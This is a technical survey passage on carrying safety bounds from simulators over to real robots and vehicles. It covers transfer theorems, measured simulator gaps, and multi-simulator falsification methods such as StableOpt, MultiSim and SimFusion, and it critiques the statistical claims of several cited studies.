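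The missing gap is easier to measure when the learned part is confined to the camera. The artificial image doesn't have to match the real one in every pixel, as long as the controller responds to both with nearly the same action. Geng and colleagues train their network to make this difference in actions small on average. An engineer could bound the difference by recording real images at 300 random states, giving the controller each real image and its artificial counterpart, and noting the largest difference in its actions. By the scenario bound, with 95% confidence, the difference would be no larger than this in at least 99% of states drawn in the same way. This bound would apply only to a single step, so the engineer would again have to work out how the errors add up over a run.

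## Carrying a simulator bound over to the real system

An engineer with a lower bound on the simulated worst case and a limit on the simulator gap can subtract the limit from the bound to get a lower bound for the real system. Akella and colleagues proved the basic theorem in their 2020 Segway study, and later papers extend it to random simulators and other measures of risk. The proof takes only a few lines, but supplying numbers that meet its conditions is much harder, and the subtraction often leaves no margin.

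### The transfer theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- in the simulator, which gives the same result every time, the robustness value is at least h* in every configuration in D;
- in each configuration, the real run stays within a distance ε of the simulated run at every moment, with probability at least 1 − λ;
- the robustness value has Lipschitz constant L, which here means that if two runs stay within a distance ε of each other, their robustness values differ by at most Lε.

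If h* ≥ Lε, then in each configuration the real system meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − λ.

To prove this, pick any configuration d. The simulated run scores at least h*. With probability at least 1 − λ, the real run stays within ε of it, and then

ρ(d, w) ≥ ρ̂(d) − Lε ≥ h* − Lε ≥ 0.

This L describes how the score depends on the run, not on the configuration as the slope limit in a grid search does. An engineer can usually read L off the requirement. The operators "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" only take the smallest or largest of several values, which never enlarges a difference, so L comes from the basic statements f(x(t)) ≥ 0. L is 1 for a limit on a tilt angle, and 2 for the separation between two aircraft that may each be up to ε from their simulated positions.

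For the braking car, h* is 5 m and L is 1. The theorem therefore covers real brakes of 7 m/s², where the gap is 3.57 m, but not brakes of 6 m/s², where the gap is 8.33 m and the car crashes. The gap is also 8.33 m for real brakes of 12 m/s², so the theorem doesn't cover them either, although the real car is then safer than the simulated one. The result is the same in both cases because the theorem uses only the size of the deviation, not its direction.

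In practice, h* and ε are both estimates. If the lower bound on h* and the limit on the gap each hold with 95% confidence, they hold together with at least 90% confidence, and so does the conclusion.

### All configurations at once

The theorem covers one configuration at a time. As an intermediate step, the published proof uses the claim that the real system passes in every configuration in D under the same disturbance. That claim requires a uniform gap, meaning that the largest deviation over all of D is at most ε with probability at least 1 − λ.

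In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) define the two kinds of gap separately, prove a transfer theorem for each, and allow the simulator to be random. If a simulated run scores at least c with probability 1 − δ₁, and the deviation is at most ε with probability 1 − δ₂, then the real run scores at least c − Lε with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. The two error probabilities are added because either condition can fail.

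To measure a uniform gap, Qin and colleagues lay a grid over D and collect paired runs in each cell. For each cell they find a deviation that a new run exceeds with probability at most δ, then take the largest of these values and add an allowance for how much the deviation can change between grid points. They state that the result covers all of D at once with probability 1 − δ, but their proof establishes this only for each grid point separately, the same error as in the 2020 proof. Their experiment with a simple simulated car used 25 cells. With δ = 5%, the union bound on the chance of at least one excess would be 125%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

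This part is easy to repair by using the largest deviation in each cell as the bound. Each cell had 650 paired runs, so a new run exceeds the largest of the 650 deviations with probability at most 1/651. The chance of an excess in any of the 25 cells is therefore at most about 3.8%.

The allowance between grid points is a harder problem. Qin and colleagues compute slopes between random pairs of starting states and use a high percentile of them, but the steepest part of D can be far steeper than the slopes between most random pairs. The paper also gives a grid spacing of 0.02, but dividing their 1-by-1 square of starting states into 25 cells would make each cell 0.2 wide. If they computed the allowance of 0.07 from the printed spacing, it is much too small. Only one of 3,500 test runs exceeded the final bound, but each run had a single starting state, so the tests support the claim for one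 configuration at a time.

### The 2020 Segway study

In the Segway study, the search found a lowest simulated margin of 0.225 radians of tilt, with the first goal at (4, 5), the second at (1, 2) and a switch after 4.885 seconds. To measure the gap, Akella and colleagues recorded 300 pairs of real and simulated runs, each pair with the same starting point, goals and obstacles, and noted the largest deviation in each pair. At least 95% of the deviations were no larger than 0.125. Since L is 1 and 0.225 is more than 0.125, they concluded that the real Segway passes with probability at least 95% in every configuration.

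Besides assuming that the search had found the minimum over D, Akella and colleagues used a gap averaged over configurations, although the theorem needs a limit on the gap for each configuration. If all 625 combinations of goals were equally likely, the real Segway could deviate by more than 0.125 every time on 31 of them and never on the others, and the overall share of large deviations would still be below 5%.

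The 95% also has no confidence level. If exactly 285 of the 300 deviations lay below 0.125, the true share below it could easily be smaller than 95%. The 285th smallest of 300 random values has only about a 43% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile. For 95% confidence, the engineer has to either use the 292nd smallest value or keep 0.125 and claim a share of about 92%. This correction is small compared with the other problems.

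A possible misprint in the formula for the distance between two states matters more. The printed formula adds the square of the tilt error to a millionth of the squares of the other errors, without taking a square root. If Akella and colleagues did take the square root, a distance of 0.125 means a tilt error of at most 0.125 radians, and the comparison with 0.225 is correct. If they used the formula as printed, the tilt error could be as large as √0.125, or about 0.35 radians. That exceeds the margin of 0.225 radians, so the theorem would not apply. A misprint is more likely, because their statement that L is 1 is true only with the square root, but only the recorded data could settle the question.

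The seven successful hardware runs, all in one configuration, are too few to make up for these weaknesses.

The same 300 pairs might have supported a stronger claim. The theorem works for any ε up to h*/L, so an engineer could fix ε at 0.225 radians instead of using the 95th percentile, then count the pairs that deviate by more than that. If none did, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence that at most 1% of configurations drawn in the same way as those in the pairs deviate by more than 0.225 radians.

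### Transferring an average

A noisy simulator gives different scores for the same configuration, so Akella and colleagues (2021) used average scores to carry the bound over to the real system. For a configuration d, they took the largest difference between a real and a simulated run in the quantity that the requirement limits, and defined the gap as the average of this difference over real and simulated runs. The average real score can then fall below the average simulated score by at most L times this gap.

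They also subtracted a penalty for variability, so that the final result is a bound on the average real score minus r standard deviations. Measuring the standard deviation would take many real runs. They used Popoviciu's inequality instead, which states that a quantity between −m and M has a standard deviation of at most (M + m)/2. Their lower bound is

(lowest simulated average) − L × (largest average gap) − r(M + m)/2.

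In the Segway experiment, Akella and colleagues limited the scores to the range from −0.05 to 0.75 and chose r = 0.2, so the penalty was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. They ran their stopping algorithm once on the simulated score and once on the gap. It returned 0.46 for the lowest simulated average and 0.38 for the largest gap, which gives

0.46 − 0.38 − 0.08 = 0.

They state that this bound holds with probability at least 0.84. Replacing their formula with the standard one for sub-Gaussian noise lowers this figure to about 0.67.

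The "real" system in this experiment was the same simulator with random errors in the starting position, heading and tilt. The experiment therefore checks the arithmetic of the transfer but provides no evidence about hardware. Akella and colleagues also ran the algorithm directly on the noisier simulator and obtained a bound of 0.31 with probability 0.92, which is consistent with the transferred bound of 0.

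The direct search took 385 tests of the noisier system, while the transfer needed only 128. But the results weren't equally useful, since the direct search gave a bound of 0.31 and the transfer a bound of 0. Akella and colleagues also assumed three times as much noise for the direct search, which makes the algorithm slower to stop.

Much of the lost margin comes from the tolerance and noise allowance that the algorithm adds to the last measurement. Together these came to 0.25 for the score and 0.11 for the gap. Working backwards, the last simulated run scored 0.71 and the last measured gap was 0.27. Without the allowances, the result would have been 0.71 − 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.36. The norm bound of 0.1 for the second search also looks too small for a measured gap of 0.27.

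### What an average leaves open

Before the penalty, the transferred bound on the average real score is 0.46 − 0.38 = 0.08. Scores range from −0.05 to 0.75, so a robot could average 0.08 and still fail most of its runs. If every failing run scores −0.05 and every passing run scores 0.75, the average is 0.75 − 0.8p, where p is the share of runs that fail. This equals 0.08 when p is about 84%. If the failing runs score just below zero instead, p can reach 89%.

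Akella and colleagues warn that a system can have a positive average score and still fail almost every time. The penalty is meant to prevent this, but with r = 0.2 it is far too small. By the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, if the average is at least r standard deviations above zero, the failure probability is at most 1/(1 + r²), which is 96% for r = 0.2. Limiting it to 5% requires r = 4.36, which would raise the penalty from Popoviciu's inequality to 1.74, more than twice the highest possible score. Even with the direct bound of 0.31, up to 49% of runs could fail.

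To limit the failure probability to 5%, an engineer has to show that the 5th percentile of the scores on the real system is at least zero. The doctoral thesis *Reliable Controller Synthesis* (Akella, 2023) works toward this with bounds on risk measures and percentiles, demonstrated on several hardware systems.

Error probabilities add up when percentile bounds are carried over to the real system. Suppose the simulated system fails in 4% of runs, and the gap is large in a different 4%. Neither problem is visible at the 5% level, yet the real system could fail in 8% of runs. The theorem for random simulators accounts for this by adding the two probabilities.

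In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) transfer a bound on the conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average score over a worst share of runs, for example the worst tenth. If that average is above zero, fewer than a tenth of runs fail, whereas an ordinary average above zero doesn't limit the failure probability in this way. They prove that the real system's worst-tenth average is at least the simulator's minus the average of the largest tenth of deviations. They also apply this subtraction to percentiles, for which it isn't valid in general.

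### How much margin the subtraction costs

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their theorem on a small race car that drives down a hallway and turns a corner. The car's controller is a neural network that steers using a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They trained six controllers and ran each one 50,000 times with each of three lidar models: an ideal one, one in which five of the 21 beams fail, and one learned from real lidar data.

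All six controllers had a positive worst-tenth average with the ideal lidar, between 3 and 8 centimetres, but a negative one with either of the other two lidar models. A controller that looks safe with a perfect sensor can therefore be unsafe with a realistic one, even when the rest of the simulator stays the same.

They then treated the model with failed beams as the simulator and the learned one as the real system, and measured the deviations in 5,000 pairs of runs per controller. For the best controller, the worst-tenth average in the simulator was −0.08 m. Subtracting the gap of 1.55 m gave a transferred bound of −1.63 m, while the measured value was −0.10 m. For the other five controllers, the bounds were between −1.75 and −2.53 m, and the measured values between −0.11 and −0.18 m. All the bounds were correct, but subtracting gaps this large would mean rejecting almost any controller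 in a hallway.

Part of the reason may be that the deviation includes differences that don't affect safety. Two cars that follow the same path at slightly different speeds can end up more than a metre apart, although both keep the same distance from the walls. One remedy is a distance measure that tolerates small shifts in time, such as the Skorokhod metric. In Qin and colleagues' simple car experiment, this metric reduced the gap only from 0.71 to 0.66.

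Their other results show the same loss of margin. In the car experiment, the first of two controllers scored at least 0.31 in 95% of runs, and subtracting the gap of 0.71 gives a bound of −0.40 for the second. Measured directly, the second scored at least 0.11, so it was safe at that level, but the transferred bound was too low to show it. In another test, two versions of an F-16's controller both had an average margin of 62.3 over the worst runs, but the transferred bound for the modified version was −138. Two different controllers may well behave less alike than a robot and a good simulator of it, so these figures are probably worse than those from a carefully built simulator.

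Randomness also widens the gap. An engineer comparing two simulators can give both the same random disturbances, but nobody can replay the same gust of wind on a real vehicle, and Cleaveland and colleagues note that matched pairs may not be available for hardware. The theorem still holds for unmatched pairs, but the gap is larger. Suppose the simulator is perfect, and the real and simulated outputs are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The two outputs differ by more than 0.78 in 5% of independent pairs, so the engineer has to subtract 0.78 even though the simulator is perfect.

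### Comparing scores on a walking robot

The gap shrinks if the engineer compares robustness values instead of whole trajectories, because differences that don't affect the requirement no longer count. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) did this with a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. A configuration consisted only of the commanded forward speed, between −0.2 and 0.3 m/s. The requirement was that the robot not exceed that speed by more than a set amount for half a second after the command, then stay within a set tolerance of it for the next second.

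They defined the gap as the average absolute difference between the real and simulated scores, and searched for the speed at which it was largest. They used an improved version of the stopping algorithm, which returns the upper edge of the Gaussian process's band. This removes the separate noise allowance that had reduced the margin so much in the 2021 experiment.

In the simulator, the lowest average score was 0.014. To see how much this figure depended on the assumed norm bound B, Akella and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each of six values of B. All 120 results lay within 0.009 of each other, well inside the tolerance of 0.02. This check is useful and easy to run in simulation, but it would not reveal an error common to all the results.

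The largest gap was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a stone ramp with a slope of about 4 degrees, where the robot had the most trouble walking backwards. Grass and sand gave nearly equal gaps. The transferred bound for the laboratory is

0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091,

and for the ramp it is −0.113.

A negative lower bound is compatible with a positive score, so these bounds don't show that the real robot will fail, although Akella and colleagues interpret them as predicting failure. Their theorem also contains an upper limit, which for the laboratory allows the lowest real average to be as high as about 0.14. A laboratory run at the highest forward speed scored −0.0454, which does show that the robot can fail. In the other environments, the robot slipped or toppled.

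Because the simulated margin was only 0.014, the simulator would have had to be about seven times more accurate to certify the robot in the laboratory. A better definition of the gap might have helped a little, because the proof requires only the difference between the average simulated score and the average real score, whereas the average absolute difference also includes random scatter. For example, with a perfect simulator and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are equal, but the average absolute difference between independent runs is one third.

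The laboratory failure also exposes a weakness in the method. Akella and colleagues attribute the failure to the battery, which weakened the motors as it drained. The search assumes that each speed has a fixed average score and that results scatter randomly around it. If the robot gets weaker during the tests, its score depends on when it is tested, and a gap measured on a full battery may be too small once the battery has drained.

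### When the simulator saves real tests

Engineers have to run the real system to measure the gap between it and the simulator, and those runs are also evidence about safety. Cleaveland and colleagues concede that anyone with enough real runs to estimate the distribution of the gap could use them to calculate the real risk directly.

The 2020 Segway study by Akella and colleagues used 300 real runs to measure the gap between the simulator and the real system. It doesn't report how many of those runs met the requirement that tilt stay below 0.7 radians. If all of them did, the zero-failure rule gives an average success probability of at least 99% at 95% confidence, without a simulator. The figure transferred from the simulator was 95%. A guarantee for each configuration would have justified the extra work, but the transferred figure didn't provide one because the gap was itself an average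 over configurations.

A simulator can reduce the number of real tests if the gap varies less across D than the score does. In the braking car with real brakes of 7 m/s², the simulated score ranges from 5 to 48.75 m, but the gap ranges only from 0.89 to 3.57 m. Suppose the engineer knows that the gap doesn't depend on the distance to the obstacle and grows by at most 0.36 m for each extra m/s of speed. If she measures a gap of 2.01 m in one real run at 15 m/s, she can conclude that the gap is at most 3.8 m anywhere in D, so the real car always has at least 1.2 m to spare. Without the simulator, she would need three real runs on a grid, and limits on the slope of the real score, to guarantee the same 1.2 m. With more inputs, the simulator can reduce the number of real runs by much more, because the number of tests in a grid grows quickly with the number of inputs.

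That saving requires limits on the slope of the gap, which are no easier to justify than limits on the slope of the score. The saving disappears where the controller switches between actions such as braking and swerving. Near the switching point, a small error in the simulator can make the simulated car brake while the real one swerves. The gap can then jump as sharply as the score, and a real test on one side of the switch gives no information about the gap on the other.

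## Searching over simulator settings and across several simulators

Subtracting a simulator gap treats every error as if it made the real system less safe. An engineer who knows which parts of the simulator might be wrong can avoid this by varying those parts. She lists the uncertain quantities, such as the deceleration or a sensor's delay, as parameters θ and chooses a set Θ of values they might take. Each θ in Θ gives a different simulator, with its own robustness value ρ̂(d, θ) for each configuration d.

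### A guarantee and a believable failure

To guarantee safety, the engineer has to show that the system passes in every configuration under every setting:

min over d in D and θ in Θ of ρ̂(d, θ) ≥ 0.

A believable failure is a single configuration that fails under every setting, so that it doesn't matter which setting is the real one. It exists if

min over d in D of [ max over θ in Θ of ρ̂(d, θ) ] < 0.

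Suppose the braking car's deceleration lies somewhere between 6 and 8 m/s². In the hardest configuration, v = 20 and s = 40, the margin is −3.33 m at 6 m/s², so there is no guarantee. At 8 m/s², the margin is 5 m in this configuration and larger in every other, so there is no believable failure either. The real car crashes in the hardest configuration if its deceleration is below the break-even value of 6.67 m/s². Further simulation can't settle whether it is, but a brake test might. If the test narrows the range to between 7 and 8 m/s², the car is safe in every configuration, with at least 1.43 m to spare. If it narrows the range to between 6 and 6.5 m/s², the hardest configuration becomes a believable failure, because the car overshoots by at least 0.77 m.

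A system can also be certain to fail somewhere without having a believable failure. Suppose a car's steering pulls to one side, but nobody knows which, and each test configuration places one obstacle on the left or the right. The car hits the obstacle only if it pulls toward it. Whichever way the car pulls, some configuration makes it fail, but no single configuration makes it fail under both steering settings.

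This approach accounts for the direction of an error. If the deceleration lies between 8 and 12 m/s², the lowest margin over all configurations and settings is 5 m, whereas subtracting the gap of 8.33 m gives −3.33 m.

Searching over θ makes the search larger because it adds inputs. Two uncertain parameters would increase the earlier five-input grid from 3,125 runs to 78,125. The engineer can avoid this increase if she knows which setting is worst, as she does for brakes.

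Drawing a random θ for each test takes less computation, but it measures the failure rate averaged over many settings, including ones that don't match the real car. If the deceleration is uniform between 6 and 8 m/s², about 0.08% of random tests fail. If the real brakes deliver 6 m/s², the failure volume is 0.73%, about nine times as much.

### Learning the setting from data

The guarantee holds for the real system only if Θ contains the real value of θ. Engineers can use measurements to construct a set that contains it with a stated confidence. Suppose an engineer measures the car's deceleration in nine stops and gets an average of 7.2 m/s². If each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7.0 to 7.4 m/s². At 7.0 m/s² the lowest margin in D is 1.43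 m, so the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the car always has at least about 1.4 m to spare.

This claim covers all configurations at once, because the bound holds for every configuration if the interval contains the real deceleration. As with a measured gap, any chance that the search overestimated the lowest margin must be added to the 5% chance that the interval misses the real deceleration.

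However, the interval assumes that the deceleration is the same in every run. In the earlier wet-road example, the average deceleration is 7.9 m/s². With more measurements, the interval shrinks towards that average, where the lowest margin is 4.68 m, but the real car still crashes in the hardest configuration whenever the road is wet. A quantity that changes from run to run requires either a set that covers its whole range or a guarantee about its distribution.

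### When no setting is right

The argument also fails if no θ reproduces the real system. Suppose the brakes deliver 7 m/s², but the controller takes 0.58 seconds to react instead of the simulated 0.5. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40.2 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 40 m away. If the engineer measured only the deceleration after the brakes engaged, the guarantee can be false even though her interval is correct. More brake tests of this kind would narrow the interval but not reveal the delay.

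Sometimes no setting fits all the measurements, which reveals such an error. A good fit is weaker evidence that there is no error, because a wrong value for one parameter can compensate for a missing parameter in the tested configurations and fail to in others.

The usual fix is to allow a small gap in addition to varying the parameters. If the reaction time could be wrong by up to 0.05 seconds, the car's position could be off by up to 1 m at 20 m/s, which reduces the 1.43 m margin to 0.43 m. The engineer has to justify the allowed gap in the same way as any other simulator gap.

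### Searching for believable failures

The minimum over d and θ is an ordinary falsification problem with extra inputs. A believable failure is harder to find because the search must also look for settings under which the same configuration passes. *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) presents StableOpt, an algorithm for finding the choice with the best worst case. Applied to −ρ̂, it searches for the configuration that fails most clearly even under its most favourable setting.

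StableOpt fits one Gaussian process to all pairs of d and θ, with a band that contains the true robustness values with probability at least 1 − ξ. It then repeats three steps:

- for each configuration, find the highest lower edge of the band over all settings, and choose the configuration where this number is smallest;
- for that configuration, choose the setting where the upper edge of the band is highest;
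- run the simulator with this pair and refit the model.

The first step picks a configuration that might still fail under every setting, and the second picks the setting most likely to make it pass. For the braking car, the second step would try the strongest brakes, and a single run at 8 m/s² would rule out the hardest configuration as a believable failure.

If the band for a configuration lies entirely below zero under every simulator setting, that configuration is a believable failure. If every configuration has at least one setting where the band lies entirely above zero, no believable failure exists, though the system may still be unsafe.

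The theorem limits the regret, which here is the difference between the reported configuration's value and the best possible one. The regret is at most η, with probability at least 1 − ξ, once the number of tests T satisfies

T ≥ C β γ / η², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, β is the square of the band's width factor, and γ is the most information that T tests can yield. For a smooth squared-exponential kernel with p inputs, T grows roughly as (1/η²)(log 1/η)^(2p). For the version of the problem in which an adversary shifts the chosen input itself, Bogunovic and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than (1/η²)(log 1/η)^(p/2). The two rates are close for few inputs but move apart as p grows.

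The formula's constants are large. With a noise level and a tolerance of 0.1, a norm bound of 1, a confidence of 95% and an assumed γ of 20, it requires about 9,900 tests. The published experiments used only 100 and replaced the theorem's width factor with a fixed value of 2, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also needs a norm bound on the joint function of d and θ, which is no easier to justify than one for d alone.

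The experiments show why an ordinary search is unsuitable when the inputs can shift. On one test function, the highest peak has a value of 20.82, but a shift of at most 0.5 in the inputs can lower it to −22.34. Under the same shifts, the most stable point never falls below −4.33. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation moved towards the highest peak, while StableOpt found the stable region. In another test, a simulated robot had to choose a single push that would work for either of two target locations. On average over 30 pairs of targets, StableOpt did better than the other methods except in the earliest rounds.

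Requiring a failure under every setting can be too strict, since it excludes a configuration that passes under just one implausible θ. *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2021) replaces the worst case with a percentile, so an engineer could look for configurations that fail under, say, 90% of the settings, weighted by their probability. As the percentile approaches the extreme, the paper's algorithm chooses the same tests as StableOpt. If the braking car's deceleration is uniformly distributed between 6 and 8 m/s², the hardest configuration fails under a third of the settings.

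In *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues optimise the average result under the least favourable distribution of θ within a stated distance of a reference distribution. They prove that their method's average regret tends to zero. For falsification, the method would find a configuration whose average robustness value is low under all of those distributions. A negative average shows that some runs fail, but most could still pass.

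### The smallest deviation that breaks a requirement

Engineers often have a best guess for θ but no trustworthy set of values around it. They can then ask how far θ has to move from that guess before the system fails. For the braking car with a nominal deceleration of 8 m/s², that distance is 1.33 m/s².

*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-layer search for this smallest deviation. The upper layer proposes a value of θ. The lower layer runs a falsification search in the simulator with that θ, and continues after the first failure to find the lowest robustness value it can. The upper layer uses this robustness value as a measure of how close the proposed θ is to causing a failure, or how badly the system fails there.

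The experiments compared uniform random sampling in the upper layer with CMA-ES, an optimiser that uses earlier results to choose where and how widely to sample. They covered seven simulated systems, including a pole balanced on a cart, a lunar lander, adaptive cruise control and a water tank. Most systems had both a classical controller and one trained by reinforcement learning, which made twelve combinations of system and controller. Each search tried 100 values of θ in two dimensions and was run three times.

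At least one method found a failure in ten of the twelve combinations. The failures CMA-ES found were usually closer, on average, to the nominal setting. For the water tank with a classical controller, their average distance was between 0.14 and 0.26 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.41 for random sampling. For cruise control with a classical controller, CMA-ES found failures in all three runs, while random sampling found one failure in 300 samples.

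But the aim was to find the smallest deviation, and an average over all the failures found measures that poorly. If we compare the closest failure that each method found in its three runs, CMA-ES did better in seven combinations and random sampling in three, so the advantage of CMA-ES is real but less consistent than the averages suggest.

Neither method found a failure in the fuel-control system with either controller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this system is always safe within the parameter range they took from Toyota, but the evidence doesn't support "always" because both layers are searches that can miss failures.

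Even a successful search gives only an upper limit on the deviation that a system tolerates. If it finds a crash at 6.2 m/s², the braking car tolerates a deviation of at most 1.8 m/s² from the nominal 8 m/s². Brake tests that put the real value within 1.5 m/s² of nominal would not show that the car is safe, because it can also crash at 6.6 m/s². A guarantee needs a lower limit on the tolerated deviation, which requires a bound on the worst case over all configurations and all settings within that distance. The distance also depends on how the parameters are scaled, so doubling the range used to normalise one parameter can change which failure counts as closest.

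### The same test in two simulators

Parameters can't describe some differences between simulators, such as how they calculate tyre forces or render pedestrians. An engineer can still run the same test in each simulator and compare the results.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) did this with an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The team used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and simplified the scene to a straight road with one pedestrian crossing it. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates. It found 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, which the team then repeated in the other one.

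| Simulator used for the search | Missed pedestrians in that simulator | Missed again in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34.1%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (89.8%) |

The table counts only collisions and near misses in which the system failed to detect the pedestrian. The rate of agreement depends heavily on which simulator the search used, so a single percentage can't describe how well two simulators match. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur, 106 were no longer even near misses, because the car and the pedestrian had moved differently. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous but the system detected the pedestrian. Only one conclusion about the causes of failure held in both simulators, namely that the system misses pedestrians when the car drives at 72 km/h or more.

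Even in a single simulator, the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Software engineers call such a test flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, were potentially flaky, for reasons such as software bugs and the rendering engine. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of the tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and the researchers discarded them.

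Discarding flaky tests is reasonable when training a classifier but dangerous when estimating risk. Suppose that out of 1,000 random tests, 10 always fail and 30 fail half the time. The failure probability is 2.5%, but discarding the flaky tests makes it appear to be about 1%. The simulator may be causing the flakiness, but those tests may also be close to a real boundary between passing and failing. It is safer to keep them and run each one several times. In *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Aliashrafi Jodat (2026) learned readable rules that predict which tests pass or fail, and found that flakiness in the data had little effect on the rules.

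### MultiSim

If a failure appears in several simulators, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) used this idea in a method called digital siblings, which searches for failures of a lane-keeping system in two simulators separately and then combines the results. The combined results predicted failures on a digital twin (a simulation of one particular vehicle) better than those from either simulator alone.

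*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, which runs each test in two simulators during the search. Ten numbers describe the road in each test, and the test fails if the car strays more than 2.2 m from the centre of its lane. A genetic algorithm searches for roads that produce a large deviation in both simulators, a small difference between the two deviations, and little resemblance to earlier tests. This is a search for believable failures, with Θ containing only the two simulators.

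The experiments covered three lane-keeping systems and every pair of the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. To check a sample of the failures, they reran each road five times in the simulator that the search hadn't used, and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed all five times. On average, this confirmed 70% of the failures found by MultiSim, 65% of those found by digital siblings and 47% of those found by searches in one simulator.

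The comparison with single-simulator searches is biased towards MultiSim because, to be confirmed, a failure found in one simulator had to recur in both of the others, while a MultiSim failure, already found in two, had to recur only in the third. The number of confirmed failures is a fairer measure. For DAVE-2, a lane-keeping system based on a convolutional network, a search in Udacity alone found about as many confirmed failures as the best MultiSim pair. MultiSim's benefit there was that it reported fewer failures that didn't recur.

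The results also depend on the system under test. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, 99% of the failures for DAVE-2 and 98% for a transformer-based system were confirmed in Udacity, but only about 25% for TCP, a system that also receives planned waypoints. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% of failures confirmed. Engineers therefore can't assume that a confirmation rate measured on one controller holds for another.

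Running two simulators also sometimes delays the first confirmed failure. For DAVE-2, the BeamNG and Donkey pair used 40% of its six-hour budget before finding one, compared with 22% to 26% for single simulators. For TCP, using two simulators was faster, taking 41% of the budget compared with 59% to 80% for single simulators. The whole study took about 1,395 hours of searching and more than 25 hours to check over 6,000 failures.

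Requiring five failures out of five is strict enough to discard many serious failures, because a road on which the car fails 80% of the time would pass this check only about one time in three. Passing also proves less than it seems to, since five failures in a row rule out only failure probabilities below 55% at 95% confidence.

MultiSim also gives low priority to roads on which the simulators disagree. Some disagreements come from differences between the simulators, such as the car steering less sharply in Udacity than in the other two. But if one simulator models tyres better than the other, a failure that appears only in the better one may be the most realistic. When the goal is a guarantee, a failure in any credible simulator counts against the system until someone explains it.

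### SimFusion

Running each test in two detailed simulators doubles the computation. To save time, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs a detailed simulator with a faster one and treats the detailed one as the reference. It pairs CARLA with a simple motion model without simulated sensors to test the driving software Autoware Mini, and BeamNG with CommonRoad, a lightweight two-dimensional simulator, to test the motion planner FrenetiX.

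They first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair. The outcomes agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all the agreement came from scenarios that passed in both simulators, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. A rule that always predicted a pass would have agreed with the detailed simulator more often than the less detailed one did. The published rates are inconsistent about which kind of disagreement was more common, but on any reading the less detailed simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed ones.

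SimFusion trains a classifier on these paired runs to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. During the search, it uses the faster simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and the more detailed one otherwise. The researchers then reran every failure from the faster simulator in the more detailed one.

| Average confirmed failures per search | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
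|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 76 | 247 |
| Car cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 16 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Collecting the training data for Autoware took another 7.4 hours. Spreading this time over six searches raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

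The classifier seems to account for the smaller part of SimFusion's improvement, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute the improvement to it. Their control experiment chose the simulator at random for each test, and SimFusion outperformed this version by 17% for Autoware and 22% for FrenetiX. The FrenetiX result implies that random choice found about 36 failures per search, so roughly 70% of the gain over the detailed simulator remained without the classifier.

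For a guarantee, the tests that passed matter more than the failures. The researchers sampled tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator and that SimFusion had never run in the detailed one. When they ran these tests in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the FrenetiX scenario. SimFusion is a good way to find failures quickly, but an engineer can't count a pass in the less detailed simulator as evidence that the test would also pass in the detailed one.

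### Errors that simulators share

Agreement between simulators is evidence, but it does not establish a bound. Suppose each of three simulators wrongly passes a dangerous configuration 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly pass it only 0.1% of the time. If the errors come from the same faulty tyre model, all three wrongly pass it 10% of the time. Three passes alone do not show the engineer which case applies.

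Simulators can easily share errors. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, and the MultiSim experiments used sunny weather and the same kind of road in all three simulators. Agreement among them is therefore not evidence of how the system would behave in rain. Neither MultiSim nor SimFusion involved a real vehicle, so a "confirmed" failure in these studies is one that recurred in another simulator.

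Several simulators can support a guarantee if the engineer knows that the real system lies between them. If the braking car stops in time in simulators with decelerations of 7 and 8 m/s², it also stops in time at every value in between, because stronger brakes always shorten the stopping distance. But these two tests guarantee nothing if the real brakes deliver only 6 m/s².

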